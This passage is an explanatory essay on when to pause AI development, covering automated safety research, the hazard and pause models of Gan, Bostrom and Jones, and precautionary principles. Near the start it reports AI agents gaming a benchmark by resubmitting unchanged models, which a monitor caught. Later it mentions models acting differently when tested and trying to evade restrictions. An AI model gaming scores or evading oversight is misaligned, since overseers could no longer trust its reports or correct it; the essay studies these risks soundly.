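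The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an earlier safety research project, from April 2026, in which nine agents ran for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power. The agents recovered 97% of the performance gap they were working on, while two human researchers recovered 23% in a week.

These studies suggest that AI can speed up sequential research as well as parallel research when each experiment is short. The agents in the August study could go through about 30 rounds of trial and error in two days. If each experiment had required five days of watching a model work, 30 rounds would have taken five months. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder failures to appear only when AI agents work on a task for days. Other failures may be so new or rare that no benchmark for them exists, so the agents would have no score to improve.

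People also need time to check the work. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the August study, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. Catching this was fairly easy because the agents' written reasoning often revealed it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry more about honest mistakes. Many tasks in alignment research have no clear test of success, so automated research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had made the next model safe. If human experts need months to check such work, cheap agents will mostly add to the backlog of unchecked research.

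### Faster research on both sides

The same tools speed up research that makes AI more capable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can rerun the code and data behind published papers and get the same results. In 2024 they succeeded about 20% of the time, and fifteen months later they had almost no room left to improve on it. This ability helps with any kind of research. Anthropic also reports that Claude now writes over 80% of the company's new code.

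Capability research may well gain more from extra money than alignment research does. Developers can often tell quickly whether a model has become better at programming or mathematics. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could improve more slowly than capability because feedback on it is harder to get.

Even if AI speeds up capability and safety research equally, the safety work may still finish too late. Suppose a dangerous capability is 24 months of research away, and learning to control it will take 24 months of research plus 12 months of observation. The safety work would finish a year after the capability arrives. If AI makes both kinds of research four times as fast, the capability arrives after 6 months. The safety research also takes 6 months, but the observation still takes 12, so the safety work still finishes a year late.

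More money for safety research alone would at first let the observation start sooner. But even if that research took no time, the observation would finish 6 months after the capability arrived. To have the answer in time, developers would have to find a quicker substitute for the observation or hold back the capability for at least those 6 months.

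## How productive must safety research be for a delay to pay?

Holding back a capability gives researchers time, but the value of that time depends on how much safer they can make AI each month. In the November 2026 version of the preprint *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan calls this the *productivity of safety research* and calculates when it is high enough for a pause to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

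Gan models an AI developer that divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research (making its models stronger) and safety research. The period studied runs from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed this takes 18 months. The developer spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety and 45% on customers, and its total computing power doubles every six months. Stronger models also speed up the research that produces their successors, so the developer makes the second half of the progress in the last three months.

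The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its *hazard* is the chance per month that it happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the monthly hazards over a period add up to H, the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11%.

### State hazard and step hazard

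Gan distinguishes two sources of danger, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *State hazard* comes from the current model's existence and builds up every month, faster if the model is more capable. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares it to the risk of an asteroid strike, which also grows with the length of exposure. *Step hazard* is the danger of moving to a more capable model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far the developer advances, and going more slowly doesn't reduce it.

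If the developer takes 30 months instead of 18 to make the same advance, the step hazard stays the same and there are 12 more months of state hazard. Slowing down in this way makes people safer only if researchers use the extra time to learn something. Gan represents what they learn as a stock of safety knowledge, S, which lowers both kinds of hazard for every later model:

hazard = [ h(F) + k(F) × speed ] × e^(−S)

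Here F is the capability of the current model, h is the state hazard per month at that capability, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and speed is how much capability the developer gains per month. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

According to Gan, the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026), similarly separate risk that comes with time from risk that comes with progress. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives the hazard formula from the 2025 version of their work as a constant times C^ε × x^β, where C is consumption and x is the share of output that society consumes rather than gives up to reduce the risk. The hazard therefore rises as the economy grows, unless society gives up a larger share of its output for safety.

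This way of accounting for risk can favour going faster. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes an earlier paper in which Aschenbrenner, writing alone, suggested that the world can already build technologies that could destroy it but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing this. If so, faster growth could shorten that dangerous period and improve humanity's long-run chances, even if it raised near-term risk.

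### What a month's pause is worth

Suppose the developer stops improving its models for a month, keeps doing safety research, and then continues exactly as it would have done, a month late. Let m be the safety knowledge gained in that month and A the cumulative hazard still ahead. The new knowledge reduces all of that hazard, which saves about m × A. But the current model also stays in the world for an extra month, which adds its own state hazard, w. The net saving is:

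mA − w

The pause reduces the probability of catastrophe if mA is greater than w.

Gan takes the numbers from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development. The group puts the probability of catastrophe at full speed at 75%, which is a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and thinks it would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped that risk. Gan treats this policy as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to have the same effect. The required m is 0.086, which means that each month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan calls this the *fitted productivity*.

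The first model is not very dangerous, so w starts at about 0.002. A month's pause is then worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117.

The table applies Gan's formulas to pauses that start later. The last column gives the minimum research productivity needed for a pause to help, assuming that the probability of catastrophe at full speed is still 75%.

| Month when the pause starts | Hazard still ahead (A) | Hazard of standing still (w) | Value of a month's pause | Later hazard that a month of research must remove |
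|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 0.2% |
| 6 | 1.34 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 0.4% |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 1.4% |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 4.8% |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.183 | −0.126 | 24% |

At the start, a pause would help even if safety research were only a fiftieth as productive as Gan assumes. By month 15, a pause helps only if research is more than half as productive as Gan assumes, and by month 17 only if it is more than three times as productive. At the fitted productivity, the value of a pause turns negative at month 15.9. By then the current model is dangerous, and less of the hazard is left for new knowledge to reduce.

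These figures are for a pause in which safety research keeps its usual 5% of computing power. If the developer also gives it the 50% that normally goes to capability research, researchers learn 2.16 times as fast under Gan's learning multiplier, and pausing helps until month 16.7. If the developer gives all its computing power to customers, researchers learn half as fast as usual, and pausing helps only until month 14.8.

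Each additional month of a long pause helps less, because the earlier months have already removed part of the hazard. Even so, a 12-month pause at the start that shifts computing from capability research to safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

### If the research yields nothing

If m is zero, a pause only adds exposure. A twelve-month pause at the start would add 0.028 to the cumulative hazard and raise the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 75.7%. The same pause at month 15 would raise the probability to about 86%.

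Slowing down without stopping can also add risk. Gan considers a rule that sets aside fixed shares of computing power for customers and safety, leaving 7.7% for capability research. This rule stretches the 18 months to 30 and, if the safety research achieves nothing, raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule making the developer do its research with models 21 months out of date would raise the probability by 16.8 points, because it adds most of its delay near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

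These figures assume that the developer resumes at its old pace after a pause. If its computing power keeps growing during the pause, it will have four times as much after a year and will get through the later, more dangerous stages faster. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start would then lower the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learned anything, while a pause that began after month 12.8 would raise it.

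This is a weak reason to pause, because it assumes that the danger of a given advance doesn't depend on how quickly the developer makes it. Gan cites Trammell and Aschenbrenner for the idea that step hazard may rise more than in proportion to speed. If it does, a developer catching up quickly after a pause could make the world less safe. This is the usual worry about a compute overhang, a stock of unused computing power that makes progress very fast once a pause ends.

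### Learn first or build first?

Safety researchers may learn more from stronger models, because they can study the behaviour that worries them and use the models as assistants. But what they learn about an early model may not apply to later ones. Gan tests both possibilities by comparing 12-month pauses that start at different times. Every pause moves the computing power used for capability research to safety research.

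| Productivity of research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start the pause | Probability of catastrophe, pausing at month 0 | Probability of catastrophe, pausing at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | all | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| three times as high | all | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| unchanged | half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| three times as high | half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

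A later pause is noticeably better only when stronger models make research more productive and early knowledge also fades. If knowledge lasts, learning early is best, even if research would be three times as productive later, because early knowledge protects people for the whole period. If knowledge fades but research doesn't become more productive, waiting two months gains only 0.03 points.

In the last row, pausing at month 0 instead of the best time loses only 3 points, while not pausing at all loses 48. A government that expected only one chance to pause should therefore probably take it, even if a later pause might be slightly better. The result depends on how long the period lasts. When Gan stretches it to 36 months, fading knowledge alone moves the best start to month 21, though pausing then is still only about one point better than pausing immediately.

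### Promising a ceiling and a deadline

A government may want to promise that the hazard will never exceed a monthly ceiling. It may also want to limit the delay, because a rival could overtake its developers. Gan asks how productive safety research must be for it to promise both the ceiling and a limit on the delay.

The ceiling in Gan's example is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% a month for each of three leading companies. Under the deadline, the developer must reach each level of capability at most 12 months later than it would have at full speed.

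Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve the hazard almost six times. At the fitted productivity, and with all computing power going to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The developer has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay. If research productivity is below 0.57 (17.2/30) of the fitted value, no plan can keep both promises.

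A productivity of 0.69 times the fitted value is enough to make a delay worthwhile. In the plan that works at this level, the developer spends the first year on safety research alone, then follows its original path exactly a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research takes only an eighth of it instead of half. The developer puts the rest into safety and serves no customers for 30 months. At a productivity of 0.69, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If research is as productive as the fitted value, the probability falls to 2%. Gan doesn't know whether any plan works between 0.57 and 0.69.

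A government that was sure of the fitted productivity could keep both promises with a much shorter delay and a much smaller loss to customers. The developer would work exclusively on safety research for 7.5 months, and customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value.

The plan depends on early knowledge remaining useful. If half of that knowledge is lost by the end, research has to be 1.07 times as productive as the fitted value for the plan to work.

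A ceiling on the hazard without a deadline can be dangerous if research is unproductive. In Gan's simulation, a developer that must stay under the ceiling slows down until researchers have learned enough for it to continue. If research is a quarter as productive as the fitted value, the developer takes 52 months longer than it would at full speed. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is still 75%, the ceiling raises it by 20 percentage points, because a moderate hazard over several years adds up to more than a high hazard that passes quickly. Even when the developer meets the one-year deadline, a hazard that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would add up to a 77% probability of catastrophe.

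### Where the numbers come from

Gan's main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not estimates from data. These include the 18 months, the 75% and 40% probabilities, the three companies and the year of permitted delay. Gan chose other inputs for illustration, such as the equal split between state and step hazard at full speed.

Other forecasts are lower. According to Gan, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10% for catastrophe. Gan therefore reran the calculations with full-speed probabilities of 25, 10 and 5%. The required productivities stayed at 0.57 and 0.69 in every case.

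They stayed the same because Gan lowered the ceiling to 0.0102, 0.0037 and 0.0018 a month as the assumed danger fell. A government that thought the danger was lower but kept the original ceiling would find that ceiling much easier to meet.

A pause lowers the risk by more percentage points when the original risk is higher. Under the same assumptions, the 12-month pause that cuts a 75% risk to 15%, a drop of 60 points, would cut a 25% risk to about 3.3%, a 10% risk to 1.2%, and a 5% risk to 0.6%, a drop of about 4 points.

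The value of a pause, mA − w, is still positive at 5%, because A and w shrink together. But the formula omits the benefits people lose by waiting. Gan calculates what customers lose and reports it next to the risk, but doesn't decide how much lost service a given reduction in risk would justify.

### Deaths that earlier AI might prevent

Bostrom measures the benefits and risks of AI in years of life. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

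He assumes that people alive now have 40 more years to live on average. If superintelligence succeeds, everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives people more expected years of life whenever the chance of failure is below about 97%. The limit is this high because the assumed gain in lifespan is so large. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

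When people can also choose to wait, safety research lowers the risk while some of them die of other causes. Let p be the current risk of a launch, r the yearly rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch (2.5% and 0.07%). Bostrom's solution implies that people should keep waiting as long as:

r × p > m₀(1 − p) − m₁

The left side is the risk that another year of research removes. The right side is roughly the chance that a person dies during that year and misses a launch that would have succeeded. The condition has the same form as Gan's, with ordinary deaths in place of the hazard of standing still.

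The table gives results from Bostrom's formula. The second column shows the minimum amount by which safety research must reduce the risk each year for any delay to be worthwhile. The last three columns show the best delay for three rates of progress.

| Risk if launched now | Yearly reduction needed for any delay to pay | Best delay if research cuts the risk by 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
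|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 10% | 20% | none | 1.6 years | 1 year |
| 25% | 7% | 2.8 years | 2.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 50% | 2% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 75% | 0.7% | 13 years | 4.5 years | 1.9 years |

Almost any progress in safety research justifies a delay if the risk is 75%, but at 5% research has to remove more than a third of the risk each year. Gan's fitted productivity is equivalent to removing about 64% a year, so a delay would be worthwhile at 5% even if research were a little under half as productive as Gan assumes. The comparison is rough because Gan's figure measures a reduction in the hazard, while Bostrom's measures a reduction in the probability.

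Bostrom also finds that the longest delays are best when safety research is fairly slow. If it is fast, researchers soon finish the necessary work. If it is very slow, people gain little by waiting, and he recommends launching early or, when the risk is extremely high, never.

Other assumptions change the best delay, usually by a modest amount. People who discount the future should wait longer, unless life after the launch would be much better than life now. People averse to gambling with their lives should also wait longer. Giving more weight to the worst off shortens the delay, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait. A medical breakthrough could matter much more. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people expected age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is.

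His most important assumption is that only people alive now count. In a footnote he cites his 2003 paper, which showed that even very long delays that reduce the risk of extinction can be best for someone who also values future generations. He wrote in a note introducing a forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had planned to analyse this view too but left it out to keep the paper from getting even longer.

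How much risk is acceptable depends partly on whose interests count. Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) also weighs the danger of launching against the danger of waiting. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and added that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Bostrom's high limits are therefore good evidence about what might be in the interests of people alive today, but they don't show what would be best for humanity over the long term.

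### The case for a late, short pause

Bostrom thinks safety research is more likely to advance in a burst, once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists but before anyone has deployed it widely, than at the steady rate assumed in the simple version of his model. Before AGI exists, researchers have to guess what the final system will be like. Once they have it, they can study it in confinement, test how it fails and use it to help with their work.

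He therefore divides the time after AGI becomes possible into four stages. Safety research advances extremely fast for some weeks or months, still fast for about a year, and then moderately for several years. After that it becomes very slow, because researchers have solved the easier problems. In most of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years once AGI exists, then deploy it. After the fast stages, another year of research usually removes too little risk to make up for the deaths during that year.

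In many of the scenarios, it is also best to reach AGI sooner than would happen by default, so that the fast stages can begin. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He doesn't think people should fix the length of the pause in advance. In one version of the model, the first AGI's risk of causing a catastrophe is unknown, and is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a new safety test each time they have cut the risk by another 20%, and a system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing the test. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. These tests help identify a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

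Gan usually finds that an early pause is best, and Bostrom usually finds that a late one is. The difference is smaller than it looks because Gan's "early" pause starts when AI can already automate all of software engineering, so Gan's result doesn't support pausing before then. Bostrom also assumes a larger increase in research productivity than Gan does.

Bostrom and Gan disagree most importantly about whether a developer can safely keep a powerful system without deploying it. In the main version of Bostrom's model, an undeployed AGI adds no danger, so the only harm from waiting is that people keep dying of ordinary causes. In Gan's model, a powerful system is dangerous as soon as it exists, and near the end a month's pause adds more hazard than a month of research removes. A late pause is sensible if developers can reliably contain the system; otherwise, they should do more of the research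 earlier, even if it is less productive then. Bostrom allows that the world might become more dangerous once AI systems are close to AGI, for example because they help people make biological weapons, and in that case he recommends shorter pauses.

Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. A pause could also create a compute overhang or turn into a permanent ban. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nonetheless describes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That description fits Bostrom's advice on reaching AGI, but it leaves out the pause he recommends afterwards.

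### Measuring the productivity of safety research

Gan says that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. Amodei argues that today's models have made this research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan sees this as a reason for optimism but doesn't think it gives regulators a figure they could use. Bostrom's rates of progress are assumptions rather than measurements.

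Existing results don't measure how much safety research reduces the chance that people lose control of AI. The AI agents that Chen and colleagues tested, for example, improved other models' benchmark scores, but a better score on a test of sycophancy or deception doesn't show how much that chance has fallen.

Researchers can't measure the hazard directly, because the catastrophe hasn't happened. They could instead give models realistic work and count lesser failures that might lead to it, such as a model trying to get round its restrictions or hide its actions. To separate progress in safety from changes in the models, they would apply the best safety methods from two different dates to the same model and compare the failure rates.

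Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model fails 40 times in a million tasks with the January methods and 25 times with the July ones. The improvement in methods would have reduced failures by about 7.5% a month, close to Gan's fitted productivity. But with so few failures, chance could easily explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from no improvement to about 15% a month.

With ten million tasks and ten times as many failures, the interval would narrow to between 5 and 10% a month. A regulator that wants to guarantee a ceiling and a deadline has to plan for the lowest productivity it can't rule out, which here is about 0.6 times the fitted value. Gan can't say whether any plan would work between 0.57 and 0.69 times the fitted value, so the researchers would need an even larger experiment.

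They would also have to apply the same methods to a stronger model to find out how much of the knowledge carries over. If the July methods reduced its failures only from 40 to 32 per million, less than half of the improvement would have carried over, and Gan's plan of learning first would need research to be more productive than the fitted value implies.

Even a large, careful experiment would have two limitations. A model may behave better when it can detect a test, so researchers would have to compare the results with records of real use. The chance of losing control also might not fall at the same rate as the failures researchers can count, especially if the methods prevent common, minor failures but miss the rare ones that matter most. Researchers could partly check this by counting severe failures separately, but they would need many more tasks to measure any change in such rare events.

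## How do severe harms and unknown probabilities change the answer?

Gan and Bostrom both start from an estimated chance of catastrophe, and the forecasts Gan collected range from 5% to 75%. Even people who accept the same estimate can disagree about how much risk is worth taking. Others doubt that anyone can estimate the chance and have proposed rules for deciding without an estimate.

### How much danger would growth justify?

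Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption per person by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He asks how many years a planner should run it before switching it off for good. To keep the model simple, all of the growth and danger come at once, and the survivors then live at the new standard for ever. (A journal published the paper in 2024.)

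The planner should keep the AI running as long as:

δ × v(c) ≤ g

Here δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate, c is consumption per person, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so v starts at about 6. At first, another year of AI brings growth of 10% against an expected loss of 6%. As people grow richer, they have more to lose, so v rises, and the planner stops when v reaches 10.

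How quickly v rises depends on relative risk aversion. When risk aversion is 1, known as logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption is worth the same. When it is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, so no amount of wealth could improve life beyond a certain limit.

The table gives results from Jones's formula.

| Yearly chance of extinction | Years of use, risk aversion 1 | Total risk | Years of use, risk aversion 2 | Total risk |
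|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 | 10% | 0.9 | 1% |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With logarithmic utility and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for consumption 55 times today's level. With risk aversion of 2, the planner stops using the AI after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57%. If the yearly risk is above about 1.7%, neither planner should use the AI at all. Making the AI safer can increase the total risk, because the planner may run it for much longer. When the yearly risk falls from 1% to 0.5%, the planner with logarithmic utility accepts a 50% chance of extinction.

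Published estimates of people's risk aversion vary too widely to settle which column to use. Jones favours values above 1, which are common in economics. With logarithmic utility, a planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, an implication Jones finds unappealing.

The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also lengthens lives. In a second version of the model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction and raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. A planner should then accept a risk of up to 4.9% with risk aversion of 2, and up to 1.9% with risk aversion of 3. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, these limits rise to 29% and 26.5%. Without longer lives, even infinite consumption would raise them only to 7.1% and 2.6%. Extra wealth is worth less and less to people who already have plenty,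 whereas longer lives offset the risk of death directly.

So it might be reasonable to take a risk for cures that would be reckless to take for wealth. This is also why Bostrom, who counts years of life, accepts such high risks.

In this model, caring more about future generations can lead to either more caution or less. When Jones discounts the future less and supposes that AI brings infinite consumption, the limit on acceptable risk at risk aversion of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same. If AI halves death rates, the limit rises from about 30% to 91%, because everyone born later would live longer too. But Jones compares using the AI with never using it. If people could wait ten years and get the same cures with less risk, later generations would lose almost nothing by the delay, and the 91% would be a poor guide to when to start.

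Jones grants that waiting may be best while safety research lowers the risk. A forum post that borrows his title, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds decisions about pauses to his model. Its author reported in August 2025 that the original code had failed to find the best answers, and that with corrected code, the best answer in some cases was to pause.

### When nobody is left to learn

Jones's planner considers a 10% chance that everyone dies no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying either way. Jones notes that many people feel the first is worse, and that their view could lead to lower limits.

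There is good reason to treat extinction differently from smaller disasters, because it leaves nobody to recover. If a disaster kills a tenth of humanity, the survivors can find out what went wrong, withdraw the technology and rebuild.

The two-period base case shows how much this matters. With a reversible deployment and a 15% chance of harm, deploying now was worth 11 and waiting for the study was worth 8.5, because people could withdraw a harmful technology once the study was finished. Suppose instead that a harmful technology kills everyone in the first period. Let V be everything else that people would have valued in the second period. Deploying now is then worth:

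11 − 0.15V

Waiting is better once V, the value of the whole future, exceeds about 17, which is less than the 20 that a safe technology would bring over the two periods. Most people would surely value the future at more than that. A working off switch would not help after extinction, because nobody would be alive to use it.

Learning from use also becomes much less attractive. In Gans's argument, a reversible deployment with a 30% chance of harm was worth 2. If the first harm kills everyone, the same deployment is worth 2 − 0.3V, which is negative once V exceeds about 7.

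This reasoning applies only when the first serious accident could leave no chance to recover and learn from it. If a limited release would cause only a limited accident, people could still learn from it. A survivable loss can also justify holding back a reversible technology if it is large enough, as any loss above about 57 per period was in the earlier figures. When the harm would end everything, waiting can still be better even if the loss in the first period is much smaller than that.

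### Deciding without a probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that estimates of catastrophic risk from AI have no proper foundation. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable record or model, so their figures are personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

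Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish uncertainty that research could remove from uncertainty that it could not. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. No measurement is likely to settle whether there will be a nuclear war in the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor compare catastrophic misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that people never intended, to the asteroid, because research could test the assumptions behind it. On that view, the lack of a good estimate is a reason to fund research.

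A decision maker can sometimes choose without a good estimate of the chance of harm. In the base case, a 30% chance and a 90% chance lead to the same decision, because both are above the breakeven value of 20%. This value falls as the harm gets worse, to about 1% if the loss is 1,000 instead of 40. Someone who knew only that the chance lay between 5% and 75% should then withhold, but a range of 0.1% to 75% would not settle the decision, because it includes values on both sides of breakeven.

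### Weak and strong precaution

Precautionary principles are meant for people in that position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces part of their appeal to the history of substances such as asbestos, whose possible harms regulators often disregarded because nobody had proved a causal link. By the time scientists had established one, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

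*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) quotes several versions of the principle. A *weak* version appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It holds that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A *strong* version appears in the Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998. It calls for precaution against threats to health or the environment even when nobody has established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

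The United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982 comes closest to treating ignorance itself as a reason to stop. Under the charter, if "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed".

The weak principle leaves the choice between research and delay almost entirely open. It prevents a government from using uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing about AI, but the government could respond with research grants, mandatory safeguards or a pause. The words "cost-effective" also require the government to count what people lose by waiting. The strong principle would keep an AI system off the market until its developer had shown it to be safe. Regulators would have to specify how much evidence was enough, as they would under any rule of "no deployment until we understand it".

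### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner looked for a version between these two in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He started from *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the base case, the worst outcome is −40 for deploying and 0 for withholding, so maximin requires withholding. It would require the same if the chance of harm were one in a million, which makes it absurd as a general rule.

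Gardiner therefore limited it to cases that meet three conditions, which he took from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- Decision makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they reject could have outcomes that they can hardly accept.

He added that the threats must be realistic. Otherwise anybody could block a technology by inventing a catastrophe.

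Different AI deployments meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Deployment | Are reliable probabilities missing? | Do the extra gains matter little? | Is the worst outcome unacceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that looks for tumours in one type of scan | No, trials can measure its errors | No, it could save lives | Terrible for some patients, but not for society as a whole |
| Publishing the weights of a model that might help people make biological weapons | Largely | Arguably, if people can already use the model through its developer | Yes, a pandemic |
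| A superintelligent AI that might cure most diseases | Yes | No, at least for people who would otherwise die | Yes, extinction |

Publishing the weights comes closest to meeting all three of Gardiner's conditions. If the developer keeps the weights private, people still get most of the benefits because they can use the model on the developer's servers, though researchers and small companies who need the weights might reasonably disagree. The conditions support a limited release more readily than a complete halt, because a halt guarantees people much less.

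Superintelligence fails the condition that the potential gains matter little, and Jones's results help explain why. When risk aversion is above 1, extra consumption has little value to people who are already well off, so a wealthy society that expects only more wealth from AI roughly meets the condition. If AI would also save their lives, the gains matter as much as what they could lose. The condition is also harder to meet for poor people, who Jones points out would be more willing to gamble because extra consumption is worth more to them. A government that applied maximin for everyone would have to decide whose minimum counts.

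*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that Gardiner's version doesn't capture what people mean by precaution. It describes several precautionary practices in navigation and claims that they fit people's intuitions better, though they can't be ranked from weak to strong. For example, a ship's captain might slow down in fog, post a lookout and keep fuel in reserve, and none of these is a stronger form of another. This is a fair objection to any single principle, and it applies well to AI, because staged release, monitoring and safeguards can't be ranked that way either. But a captain still has to decide whether to leave port in a storm, and Gardiner's conditions are meant for choices like that.

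*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* raises problems for versions of the principle that can override ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and it lists Gardiner and the philosopher Daniel Steel as supporters of such versions. One difficulty for these rules is setting a risk threshold. A regulator who forbids any added chance of catastrophe, however small, could approve almost nothing. If the regulator forbids only deployments with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe, ten deployments with a 0.9% chance each would all pass, although together they carry a risk of almost 9%. The regulator would need to limit the total risk, and would then have to compare the deployments' benefits to decide which ones to allow.

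### Delay has dangers too

Sunstein accepts that governments needn't be certain of harm before they regulate, and that even a small chance of disaster can justify a large expense. But he objects that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance. Every choice creates some risk, including doing nothing, so a regulator who applied the principle consistently would have to forbid both the new technology and a ban on it.

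Suppose an AI system for designing medicines would save 25,000 lives a year (an invented figure). A government could release it now or spend a year on safety research first. The strong precautionary principle forbids both options, because the system might cause a catastrophe if released, and patients would die waiting for treatments if it were delayed.

If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the delay saves lives on average only if the research lowers its chance by more than 2.5 percentage points. If it would kill all eight billion people alive, the research only has to lower its chance by more than one in 320,000. Delay is therefore much easier to justify when the catastrophe is more severe, though people still die because of the delay. But no experiment could measure such a small change in probability, so anyone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about probabilities will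 not trust a conclusion that depends on it.

Sunstein thinks the strong principle seems useful because people look at only some of the dangers. They dislike losses more than they value equivalent gains, and they notice harms that come easily to mind. They also tend to assume that nature is benign and that danger comes from new technology. In the example, the patients who would die during the delay are easy to overlook because their treatments don't exist yet. The same habits can lead people to neglect a catastrophe that has never happened, since it doesn't come easily to mind.

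Steel's reply is that a precautionary principle has to be proportionate. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, he builds each version from a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. The parts can vary with the context, but every version must pass two tests:

- *Consistency*: the version must not also advise against the precaution it recommends.
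- *Efficiency*: it must favour less costly precautions over more costly ones.

Under one version of the precautionary principle that Steel favours, people should phase out or heavily restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible way for it to cause a catastrophe. To check that this rule is consistent, a regulator asks whether the restriction could plausibly cause a catastrophe too. If "catastrophe" means human extinction, delaying new medicines by a year does not count as one, so the regulator can apply the rule consistently and delay them. If the word includes 25,000 avoidable deaths, the delay also violates the rule, and the regulator has to change the rule.

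Steel answers the charge that precaution is incoherent, but his answer shifts the disagreement to what counts as a catastrophe. People who think first of patients will define it differently from those who think first of extinction.

The regulator could exempt the medicine-designing system from a general delay, or let a few supervised laboratories use it. If either step removed nearly all of the danger, a full halt would fail Steel's efficiency test, because a less restrictive precaution would be enough. But if the danger came from the system merely existing on the developer's computers, limiting the number of users would achieve little, and a stricter measure might pass.

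### Who has to prove what?

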